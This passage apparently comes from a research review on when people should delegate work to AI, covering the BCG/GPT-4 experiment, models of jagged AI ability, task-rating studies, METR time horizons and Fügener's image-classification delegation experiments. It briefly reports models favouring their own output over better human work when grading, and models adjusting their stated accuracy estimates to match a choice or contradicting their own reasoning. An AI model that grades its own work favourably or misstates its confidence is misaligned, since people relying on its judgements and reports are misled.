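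Each consultant first did a practice task without AI to give the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write good prompts. About half of the consultants (385) worked on tasks that suited GPT-4, and the other 373 worked on a task that did not. Good work could help their careers, since BCG told supervisors about the top 20% and denied the bottom 5% a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses.

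For the tasks inside the frontier, consultants worked through 18 steps in launching a new shoe, such as proposing at least ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce useful work on such tasks from simple prompts.

The task outside the frontier took more effort to design. The researchers wanted a problem that consultants would solve but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions. They adapted the kind of business case BCG uses in job interviews and asked consultants to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The consultants received a spreadsheet of figures and a set of notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but anyone who read the interviews carefully would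 find details that changed what the figures meant. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all of this material.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside the frontier* | | | |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| *Outside the frontier* | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
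| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

AI made the consultants faster on both the shoe tasks and the brand case, but it made them more likely to be wrong on the brand case. Averaged over the two AI groups, the share of correct answers on that case was 19 percentage points lower than among consultants without AI. The consultants with prompt training did best on the shoe tasks and worst on the brand case. The roughly ten-point gap between the two AI groups on the brand case is weak evidence that the training did harm, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

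The coherence scores in the last row came from graders who did not know which brand was correct. They rated the recommendations written with AI as clearer and more persuasive, even among the wrong ones. If Dell'Acqua and colleagues had relied on these grades alone, they would have concluded that GPT-4 helped with the brand case. When a task has a correct answer, researchers therefore need to check whether people reached it, because a wrong recommendation can still be well written.

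The shoe tasks had no correct answers, so the researchers relied on grades, and the size of the benefit depended on who gave them. Business students rated the work done with AI 30% to 34% higher than the work done without it. Design students with experience in footwear put the improvement at 12% to 14% when they scored only the creativity of the shoe ideas, but at 36% to 39% when they graded all 18 tasks. GPT-4's grades showed an improvement of 17% to 19%, mainly because it gave the consultants without AI an average of 7.1, while the business students gave them 4.4. Every set of graders rated the work done with AI higher, so it is much more certain that AI helped than how much it helped.

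The researchers assigned AI to the consultants instead of letting them choose which tasks to do with it, so the experiment can't show how well people find the frontier on their own. It does show that the frontier matters, since consultants who used GPT-4 on the wrong side of it did 14 to 24 percentage points worse. The brand case is also a single task that the researchers selected, after several rounds of testing, because GPT-4 was bad at it, so it can't show how common such tasks are in a consultant's week.

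The experiment also had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone. Consultants could decide what to do with its output, so the brand case tested reliance as well as delegation. GPT-4's answer was wrong, yet 60% to 71% of the consultants who had access to it answered correctly, so many of them must have rejected its conclusion or guided it to a better one. If consultants had handed over the whole case and accepted the result, accuracy would have dropped much more than it did in the experiment.

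### Why an average score does not settle a single task

The brand case alone took 373 consultants, so nobody is going to run an experiment that large for every task in a job. Looking up an AI model's average score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is much easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows why an accurate average can still mislead someone with a particular task to do.

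Gans compares the range of possible tasks to a bridge and the AI's knowledge to the pylons that hold it up. The AI is reliable close to a pylon and unreliable in the middle of a long span. Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length. A person at a random point on the bridge is therefore standing on a span that averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If she is only safe on spans shorter than 6 metres, she will wrongly conclude from the 5-metre average that she is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

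Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the bridge much safer, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans. Similarly, a larger AI model can make fewer errors overall while its remaining errors stay just as unevenly spread. This would explain why people keep running into surprising failures even as benchmark scores rise.

The full version of the model places tasks along a line and scatters points where the AI knows the answer at random, with an average of *λ* points per unit of length. Between two known points, the correct answer drifts unpredictably and the AI has to estimate it. If a task lies at distance *s* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

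*s*(*X* − *s*)/*X*.

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it averages *X*/6 over a gap of length *X*. The average gap has length 1/*λ*, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is twice as long on average, because long gaps contain more tasks. The expected error is therefore 1/(3*λ*), double the result of using the average gap length.

Gans then asks when a person should use the AI. Using it on a task is worth 1 − (expected error)/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which the AI is still worth using, and not using it is worth 0. If she can't tell which tasks the AI does well, she should use it for everything when 1/(3*λ*) is below *q* and for nothing when it is above. If she can see the expected error for each task, she should use the AI only where that error is below *q*.

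The difference is largest in relative terms for an AI that is barely worth using. When 1/(3*λ*) equals *q*, someone who can't tell the tasks apart gains nothing on average from the AI. Under the same assumptions, someone who can see the errors would hand over about 61% of her tasks and gain an average of 0.34 per task, all of it from delegation judgement. A perfect AI would be worth 1 per task.

The exact doubling assumes that people's tasks fall evenly along the line. AI companies have good reason to train their models on the kinds of task people bring most often. If they do, more of users' tasks would fall near the pylons than Gans supposes. Gans acknowledges that the same AI can look better or worse depending on which parts of the line a benchmark samples. But wherever the tasks fall, a user can't tell from the average error how large the error will be on a particular task.

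An average can also rank two AI models wrongly for a given task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so a programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

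### Matching an AI's abilities to the demands of a job

An evaluator can measure several of an AI's abilities separately and compare them with what each task requires, instead of relying on a single average. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. You can say whether she will clear the next bar if you know that she can jump two metres, but not if you know only that she has cleared 85% of her attempts.

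Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of abilities such as planning, language and social understanding, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers began with 18 abilities, dropped two because the models' ratings did not agree, and grouped the rest into eight sets of abilities that tended to occur together. They then used a statistical model to estimate how strong each of six AI systems was in each set, based on which questions the system got right.

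To find out what jobs require, they surveyed employees in six broad areas of work and kept 410 responses. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their role from a list of 18 and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most. An AI's suitability for an activity is the average of the AI's scores on those abilities, weighted by these points and calculated on a logarithmic scale.

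The results are more useful for choosing an AI than for choosing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems barely changed across activities. Employees in very different jobs had given most of their points to the same few abilities, mainly planning, memory and language, so the formula scored the activities in much the same way. Yet the systems' abilities were very uneven. They were strong in general knowledge but weak at keeping track of objects that are out of sight, and could unexpectedly fail at a job that requires this. Employees seldom picked this ability, possibly because people use it without noticing.

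Researchers can't use the scores to determine whether people delegated the right tasks. The scores rank AI systems by how well they match an activity, but they don't give the chance that a system will succeed, and Prunty and colleagues did not put human workers through the same tests. When they tested the method on simulated AI systems with known abilities, it ranked about 90% of pairs correctly. However, the simulation shared the method's assumptions, so this result only checks that the calculations work. Nobody has yet compared the scores with results on real tasks. The benchmarks were also mostly text, and the researchers tested the models without the tools and external memory that workplace systems often have.

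### Asking language models to rate the tasks

Language models can rate thousands of tasks for very little money. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two of them rate all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the United States government's database of occupations. The raters were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, both made by Anthropic. For each task, they judged what AI agents available in October 2026 could do and picked one of four levels:

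- no meaningful role for the AI;
- augmentation, where a person does the task with AI help at each step;
- partial delegation, where the AI completes substantial steps but a person must do at least one essential step or check and correct the work;
- full delegation, where a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

When the two models disagreed, the task received the lower rating. Partial delegation was the most common rating, given to 47.6% of tasks, and only 2.4% were rated for full delegation. After weighting the tasks by employment in 146 countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño concluded that AI agents could at least partly take over 35.2% of working time.

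The raters agreed with each other fairly well. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The two models had a kappa of 0.77 with each other. A group of people who rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers had a kappa of 0.85 with the combined rating. Claude Opus 5.5, which could search the web, had a kappa of 0.87 with the combined rating on a sample of 1,500 tasks.

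The raters differed greatly in how generous they were. Sonnet's ratings alone would put the worldwide share at 35.3%, and Haiku's at 51.4%. The combined figure is close to Sonnet's because it uses the lower rating when the two differ. The wording of the instructions also affected the ratings. With neutral instructions, Sonnet rated 37.6% of the 1,500 sampled tasks as at least partly delegable. When the instructions described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, it rated 56.8% of the same tasks that way.

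The human raters and the models disagreed mainly about whether someone has to check the work. The raters considered 50 of the 300 tasks fully delegable, but the models rated 42 of those only partially delegable. This disagreement matters to a worker deciding whether to delegate, because checking can use up the time that delegation saves.

A deeper problem is that nobody did any of the tasks, which was also true of the surveys of workers, so the raters could agree closely and still be wrong. All three models came from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and one of the paper's two authors led the human raters. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño acknowledge all this and advise readers to treat every number as a model's judgement. The ratings also leave out how well a person would do each task, and they are based on general descriptions of work, whereas a model's forecast of its own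 success concerns a specific task. The ratings are a poor substitute for testing the tasks, but they could help a researcher choose which ones to test.

### Grading AI on an employer's own work

Grading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, as Hong and colleagues did, takes much more effort than running an ordinary benchmark. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to gather background information and use tools as an employee would.

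The extra work revealed differences that the benchmarks had not shown. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index, but Hong found that Fable scored 17 points higher on the staff's tasks. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use a model as the grader.

This method comes closest to what an employer needs, because it uses the employer's own tasks and standard. But it grades only the model's work, which is half of what a researcher needs to tell which tasks the model does better. A model that falls short of the standard for an employee may still do better than a particular employee on a bad day. To find that out, a researcher would need to have people's work graded in the same way, without telling the graders who did it.

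### How quickly an answer key expires

An answer key describes one version of an AI, and the next version may make it wrong. METR's measurements of time horizons give a rough idea of how fast this happens. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR has people and models separately attempt the same tasks, most of which involve software.

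In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

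As a rough calculation, suppose that the tasks in a test of delegation judgement take people between 15 minutes and 64 hours, spread evenly over the eight doublings in that range, and that the AI becomes the better choice for a task once the AI's horizon passes the task's length. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an eighth of the answers would change in that time. To keep at least 90% of the answer key correct, the tester would have to run the latest AI on the tasks again about every three months. Requiring a success rate higher than 50% would delay each change, but the answers would still change at the same rate.

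The horizon would grow from 27 hours to more than 64 in four or five months. The AI would then be the better choice for every task in the test, so the test could no longer measure people's judgement. The tester would need longer tasks and people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

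Findings about which tasks AI does better probably stay accurate longer where success is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can use the results for training. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For work like that, keeping the task rather than handing it to AI may remain the right choice for some time.

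Epoch AI's experience shows that an answer key can stay the same while the AI improves quickly. When a senior researcher there tried to automate his own job one February, AI failed every task. By October 2026 the best models averaged 65% on a larger set of tasks, and three weeks later Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But even Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard for an employee on every task, so a record of only passes and failures would have shown no change. The result also depends on the standard, since two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. An answer key should therefore include scores as well as verdicts, so that a tester can see which answers are about to change.

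The kinds of mistakes AI makes also change. Mollick (2026), one of the researchers on the BCG experiment, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the new model still does much worse than people on parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts and are now harder to describe. If this is right, a consultant who learned in 2023 to watch for GPT-4's typical mistakes would now be watching for the wrong ones.

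A tester can measure how much difference a new model makes without rebuilding the whole answer key. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same piece of training software run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a trial can show that an answer key has become unreliable, but it can't supply the new answers because it has no group working without AI.

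For software and other work with checkable answers, making a new key every three months is a reasonable minimum, and any test needs a new key when its participants switch models. If the test measures people working with AI, most of the cost recurs because each new model needs a fresh sample of people. If it compares people working alone with AI working alone, the researchers can keep the human results and rerun only the AI. They should also keep the old keys so they can fairly score each choice against the AI the person had at the time. A consultant who didn't give the brand case to GPT-4 in 2023 chose well, even if a current model would solve it.

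## Experiments in which people choose item by item

In a delegation test, participants work through a series of instances and decide each time whether to do the work themselves or hand it to an AI. Researchers can then score these choices against an answer key. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) describes two such experiments, with 902 participants in total. The detailed results are in a revised manuscript, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. Its main figures match those in the first version, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019), and its conclusions match those in the abstract of the published article.

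### Designing the choice

The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and gave each the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants saw ten possible labels, such as ten breeds of dog, with 13 example pictures for each label. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the delegation group, a button for passing the image to the AI appeared at a random place among the answers.

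When a participant pressed the button to delegate an image, the AI's answer counted as hers and she never saw it, so the experiment measured delegation, not reliance. Participants earned 50 cents plus five cents for every correct answer, including the AI's. If the researchers had paid them only for their own correct answers, they would have had a reason to keep images that the AI would label better. Delegating also saved effort, because it took one click, while finding the right label could mean looking through 130 example pictures.

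The researchers told participants at the start how accurate the AI was, because otherwise it would have been hard to tell whether someone had misjudged the AI or their own ability. But the figure was only an average over all the images.

Participants in the two main experiments did not find out whether their answers were right. With feedback, the experiments would have measured how fast people learn as well as the judgement they bring with them. Fügener and colleagues also left feedback out because earlier research had found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

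In the second experiment, participants also rated their certainty about each image from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). These ratings let a researcher tell whether someone who kept an image and got it wrong was sure of her answer or kept the image despite having doubts.

The researchers also had 149 other people classify all 100 images without AI, and ran the AI on all 100. This gave them human and AI results for every image, including those that delegators tended to hand over.

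### What people and the AI achieved

The first experiment, in August 2018, also tested having the AI delegate images to people, which Fügener and colleagues call inversion.

| Who classified the images | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | −41% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% | −23% |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% | 78% |
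| Upper bound | 89.9% | 100% |

People who could delegate did 2.4 percentage points better than people who worked alone, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The people who could delegate did three points worse than the AI. Someone who delegated all 100 photographs to the AI without looking at them would have earned about 15 cents more than the average person in that group.

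The upper bound counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI classifies it correctly. The AI got 77 of the 100 images right, and people working alone typically got about 13 of the 23 it missed, so the upper bound is about 90. People got about 72 right, and the AI got about 18 of the 28 they missed, which gives the same total.

A person could therefore reach the upper bound without knowing anything about the AI, by keeping every image she would get right and delegating the rest. She can't lose by handing over an image she would have got wrong, however bad the AI is. So Fügener and colleagues argue that the most important ability in delegation is metaknowledge, or knowing what one can and cannot do.

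The AI followed the same kind of simple rule. The classifier gives each label a score that can be read as the probability that the label is correct. If the highest score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI handed the image to a person. Otherwise it classified the image itself. Accuracy stayed above 84% for every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81, so the exact threshold made little difference.

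The rule worked partly because the scores were well calibrated, meaning that they matched actual success rates. The average top score was 0.769, and the AI got 77 images right. The rule also needed discrimination, meaning lower scores for the images the AI got wrong than for those it got right. Without it, a classifier could have given its answer a score of 0.77 on every image and been just as well calibrated, but it would never have delegated anything.

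Nearly all of the 146 people paired with the AI were useful partners. Only three brought the joint result below 77%. The AI kept the images it was likely to get right, which limited how much a weak partner could lower the joint result.

The 146 participants classified all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the rule would have used, so no AI sent images to people during the experiment. In a real workplace, people would receive only the images the AI found hard, and they might find that work more interesting or more tiring. Schemmer, Vetter and colleagues point out that much of the research on AI that delegates to people has used simulated human answers, which leaves open how people perform when they receive delegated work.

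The classifier also had the advantage of working on the kind of photograph it was trained on. Fügener and colleagues tested how much this mattered by lowering the resolution of the images, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. With a threshold of 0.50, delegating to people still raised accuracy by about nine points. They found that threshold by trying many on the same data, but every threshold below 0.95 did better than either the AI or people alone. The classifier's scores were evidently still useful on images much worse than its training images.

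### Hard images and certainty

To find out why people delegated badly, Fügener and colleagues sorted the images by how many people working alone had classified them correctly. Participants delegated sensibly on the 59 images that at least 70% of these people got right, handing over about 18% of the hardest of these images but only about 2% of those that everyone got right.

On the other 41 images, difficulty made no visible difference. Participants passed an image to the AI between 17% and 19% of the time, whether one in five people or two in three could classify it on their own.

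Fügener and colleagues describe delegation of the hard images as random. That is a fair description of the average, but individuals may have chosen less randomly. An image that is hard for most people can be easy for someone who owns dogs, and if she classifies it herself while others delegate it, all of them may be choosing well.

The certainty ratings from the second experiment are more informative about this because they show how often people in the baseline group, who received no advice about delegating, were right about the images they kept.

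| Certainty rating | Accuracy on images kept |
|---|---|
| 1 (uncertain) | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 (certain) | 87% |

People had some metaknowledge, since they were twice as accurate when they were certain as when they were uncertain. But they were still wrong about 13% of the time when they gave the highest certainty rating. When they gave the lowest, they were right far more often than the 10% expected from picking a label at random, so they still had some idea of the answer.

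Average ratings followed the same pattern as delegation. Among the easier images, they rose from about 2.9 to 3.9 as difficulty fell. Among the 41 harder images, they stayed close to 2.8, whether most people or hardly anyone could classify the image.

### Explaining and enforcing the rule

People might delegate badly because they can't judge their own ability, because nobody has told them a good rule, or because they don't want to use the AI. The researchers designed the second experiment, with 453 new participants, to separate these explanations. The baseline group could delegate as before. Another group also received a rule modelled on the AI's, which was to classify an image only when certain (a rating of 4) and delegate it otherwise. For the last group, the researchers enforced the rule. They removed the delegation button and automatically sent the AI every image that a participant rated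 from 1 to 3.

| Group | Images delegated | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.1% | 74.8% | −17% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% | −2% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% | 4% |

The shares are calculated from the AI's accuracy and the upper bound from the first experiment. Explaining the rule more than doubled the amount people delegated but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could well be chance. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. Neither group was reliably more or less accurate than the AI alone.

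Both groups delegated more of the hard images than the baseline group did, but neither clearly favoured the hardest ones. The 2019 analysis sorted the images slightly differently. In that analysis, people who knew the rule delegated more as the hard images got harder, but the pattern was too weak to rule out chance.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that a lack of metaknowledge was the cause. People who heard the rule followed it, so they seem to have been willing to use the AI. In all three groups, people acted consistently on their own impressions by delegating the images they felt unsure about, but those impressions were poor when the images were hard.

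### Was a lack of metaknowledge the cause?

The size of the remaining gap is good evidence for this conclusion. The baseline group was 15 points below the upper bound, and enforcing the rule narrowed that gap by less than three points. Better self-knowledge could have closed the rest, because someone who knew exactly which images she would get wrong would have reached the bound.

But the rule may have been part of the problem. Under the rule, people were supposed to hand the AI images with a rating of 3, because they would get fewer than 77% of those right. The 77% was the AI's accuracy on all 100 images, and it probably did worse on the ones people were unsure about, since some of those were hard for the AI too.

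The group that had heard the rule had an overall accuracy of 76.7%. If its members were right about 87% of the images they kept, as the baseline group was when certain, then the AI got only about 57% of the images it received right. For the AI to have got 77% of them right, people would have had to be right about only 77% of the images they kept, which seems low for images they mostly felt certain about.

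People in the baseline group got 68% of their level-3 images right, so handing such images to the AI may have lowered accuracy. Delegating only at levels 1 and 2 might have worked better with the same self-knowledge, but the researchers did not test that rule. A person with perfect metaknowledge can decide what to delegate without knowing how good the AI is. A person who is unsure also needs to know how accurate the AI is on the images she is unsure about, and participants knew only its average accuracy across all images.

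Some people also seemed reluctant to delegate. When the rule was enforced, average reported certainty on the hard images was about 3.2, versus about 2.8 in the baseline group. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some participants may have claimed to be certain so that the image would not go to the AI. If so, reluctance was an obstacle as well as lack of metaknowledge.

Showing people their mistakes had no effect in two tests by Fügener and colleagues, although it ought to help if people don't know what they are bad at. In a study of 604 people, reported in the 2019 version, half the participants learned the correct answer after each of the first 50 images. Half of each group could then delegate during the next 50. Feedback changed accuracy by less than one point, and people delegated 20% of the images with feedback and 19% without it.

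The revised manuscript omits this study, although it bears on the main finding. Being able to delegate raised people's accuracy from about 71% to 76%, a gain far too large to be due to chance, and brought them roughly level with the AI. The 2022 abstract's statement that people "did not benefit from delegation to the AI" is therefore too strong. They gained a little in some samples and more in others, but never clearly did better than the AI alone.

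The second test of feedback, in February 2021, had 289 participants. Half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after every image. They got 54.4% right and delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for those who got no feedback. Fügener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to carelessness among online workers during the pandemic, which other researchers had also noticed.

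Carelessness doesn't explain why so few people pressed the button, though. Pressing it was as quick as guessing, and anyone who pressed it every time would have got 77% right and earned over a dollar more than the average participant. Yet half the participants delegated at most one image in 100. They could have done better if they had realised that they were worse than the AI overall, even without knowing which images they were bad at.

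### Knowing one's general level of ability

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, directly measured how well people know their own ability. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. They randomly assigned 493 of them to see an AI's estimate alongside half of the photographs. These participants saw the AI's estimate before they answered, so the experiment measures reliance rather than delegation, but they still had to weigh their own ability against the AI's.

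Caplin and colleagues measured calibration by how closely each person's average confidence matched how often they were right. About 80% of people working alone were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 points.

The AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly ten points, and skilled people with poor calibration gained the least. Overconfident people lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people mainly on those where it was wrong.

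The AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.84 points to 3.86, a 34% reduction. When Caplin and colleagues simulated perfect calibration for everyone, the gap fell to 2.30 points, 61% less than without AI. The less able participants also tended to have worse calibration, so they gained less from the AI than they could have. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a summary of the version published in *Management Science*, gives the same percentages.

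The 34% is an experimental result, since the researchers randomly chose who would see the AI's estimates. The 61% is an extrapolation because they could not randomly assign calibration. Well-calibrated people may also have been more careful or more interested in the task, and calibration training would not necessarily give people those qualities. The results did hold when the researchers controlled for scores on a short intelligence test.

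This measure of calibration also doesn't capture whether people can tell which items they will get wrong, an ability they need when choosing what to delegate. Someone who is right about 65% of the photographs and says she is 65% confident about every one is perfectly calibrated by this measure. She could correctly decide to let a better AI do all of them, but she couldn't pick out the ones she should do herself.

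Caplin and colleagues studied poor calibration, which is a different weakness from the poor discrimination that Fügener and colleagues found on hard images. Good calibration would have stopped a participant in the 2021 study from keeping nearly every image. To beat the AI, she would also have needed discrimination, because without it she could not tell which images to keep.

### Delegation in the wider research on people and AI

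Fügener's participants did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, which is a common result in research on people and AI working together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

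Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. The second figure, like the share of the possible gain, is zero when the combination equals the better party, but it doesn't account for how much better the combination could have been.

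The average also hides big differences between experiments.

| Experiments | Effect compared with the better party alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The figure for creative tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices is more reliable. The largest contrast depends on whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and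 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In Caplin's experiment, people with low ability also tended to be poorly calibrated, which fits this idea. But some of the contrast would be expected even if people overruled the AI at random, because this usually makes the result worse when the AI is usually right and does less damage when it is often wrong.

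The meta-analysis contains very little evidence about delegation, however. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave separate parts of a task to people and to AI. Their average effect was 0.22, but plausible values ranged from −0.42 to 0.87. The researchers had fixed the division in advance, so these experiments couldn't show how well people divide work themselves. The search terms for the meta-analysis included "assist", "help" and "collaborate" but not "delegate", so it may have missed some relevant studies.

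Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the meta-analysis's overall result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Across the 74 papers it covered, they found that a typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers.

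The average effect compared with the better party was 0.12 in the conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with an effect of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A plausible reason is that people can learn from feedback which explanations to trust.

These comparisons are between studies that also differed in many other ways, and Berger and colleagues found none that had varied feedback at random. Fügener's two feedback studies did vary it at random, and feedback made no difference in either. That is stronger evidence about delegating images, but it may not apply more widely. Learning that she confused two breeds of dog does little to help a participant with a photograph of a kitchen tool, and the AI gave no explanations. Feedback is more likely to help when the same kind of task recurs, as it does in most jobs.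 Training trials have tested this more directly.

### Language models in place of the classifier

Fügener and colleagues write that modern AI can delegate well because "it knows what it knows well and what it does not." Their experiments support this for one image classifier, which chose among a fixed set of labels and gave each a score. A language model answers in words, and people using one at work rarely see a score. If the model decides which questions to hand off, its decisions may be only weakly related to how likely it is to answer correctly.

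In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), language models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Models that explained their choices sometimes changed their estimate of their own accuracy to fit the choice, or made a choice that contradicted their reasoning. In one case, a model estimated both its own accuracy and its teammate's at 36%, wrote that it had no confident knowledge of the subject, and chose to answer anyway.

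*Nudgeability* (2026) describes experiments on how easily one can change a language model's choice to answer a question itself or delegate it to a software tool. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning, inserted a sentence expressing confidence, doubt or neither, and let the model continue. A neutral sentence usually made almost no difference, but it changed the delegation rate by at least three percentage points in four of 18 combinations of model and task. The largest change was in the open model Qwen3-32B, which delegated 31.4 percentage points less often, a bigger drop than the confident sentence produced.

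A sentence that gives no information about a question should not affect who answers it. The classifier's score depends only on the image, so the rule that worked for Fügener and colleagues may not work for a language model that decides for itself. Newer models may be more consistent, and researchers can also ask a model to explicitly estimate its chances of answering correctly, which may be more useful than its choice.

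No one seems to have directly replicated Fügener's experiments with a language model yet. A replication would take more work, because a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Researchers would have to run it several times on each question to estimate its success rate, whereas the classifier needed only one run. They would also have to stop participants from consulting the model before deciding whether to delegate, although many people normally use chatbots that way.

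Some indirect evidence suggests that people can gain from language models by following the rule Fügener and colleagues taught. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalysed that work and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that some of the improvement came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, without judging its arguments. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

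If people did gain in this way, the kind of question may have made it easier. People usually notice when they don't know a fact, but they can feel sure they recognise the breed of an unfamiliar dog. Tests of delegation should therefore cover several kinds of task before anyone draws general conclusions about how well people delegate.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an ordinary software interface in which people can create, read, change or delete records themselves or ask a language-model agent to do it. It records each handover as it happens, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would delegate. The choices also carry very different risks, since reading a record is harmless but deleting one may be hard to undo. In Fügener's experiments, by contrast, every mistake cost a participant the same five cents.

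## How people judge what the AI can do

The worker in the six-task example made a mistake by keeping task 2, because she would succeed at it 80% of the time and the AI would succeed 95% of the time. Her choice alone doesn't show why she made that mistake. She may have thought the AI would succeed only 60% of the time, or she may have judged the AI correctly and overrated herself. She may also have expected the AI to save less time than it would. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to ask her how likely she thinks the AI is to succeed at each task.

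A correct choice can also hide a wrong belief about the AI. She was right to keep task 1, where her chance of success is 90% and the AI's is 50%, but she would have made the same choice if she had put the AI's chance at 5% or 85%. Either belief could lead her to choose wrongly on a similar task that she does less well herself.
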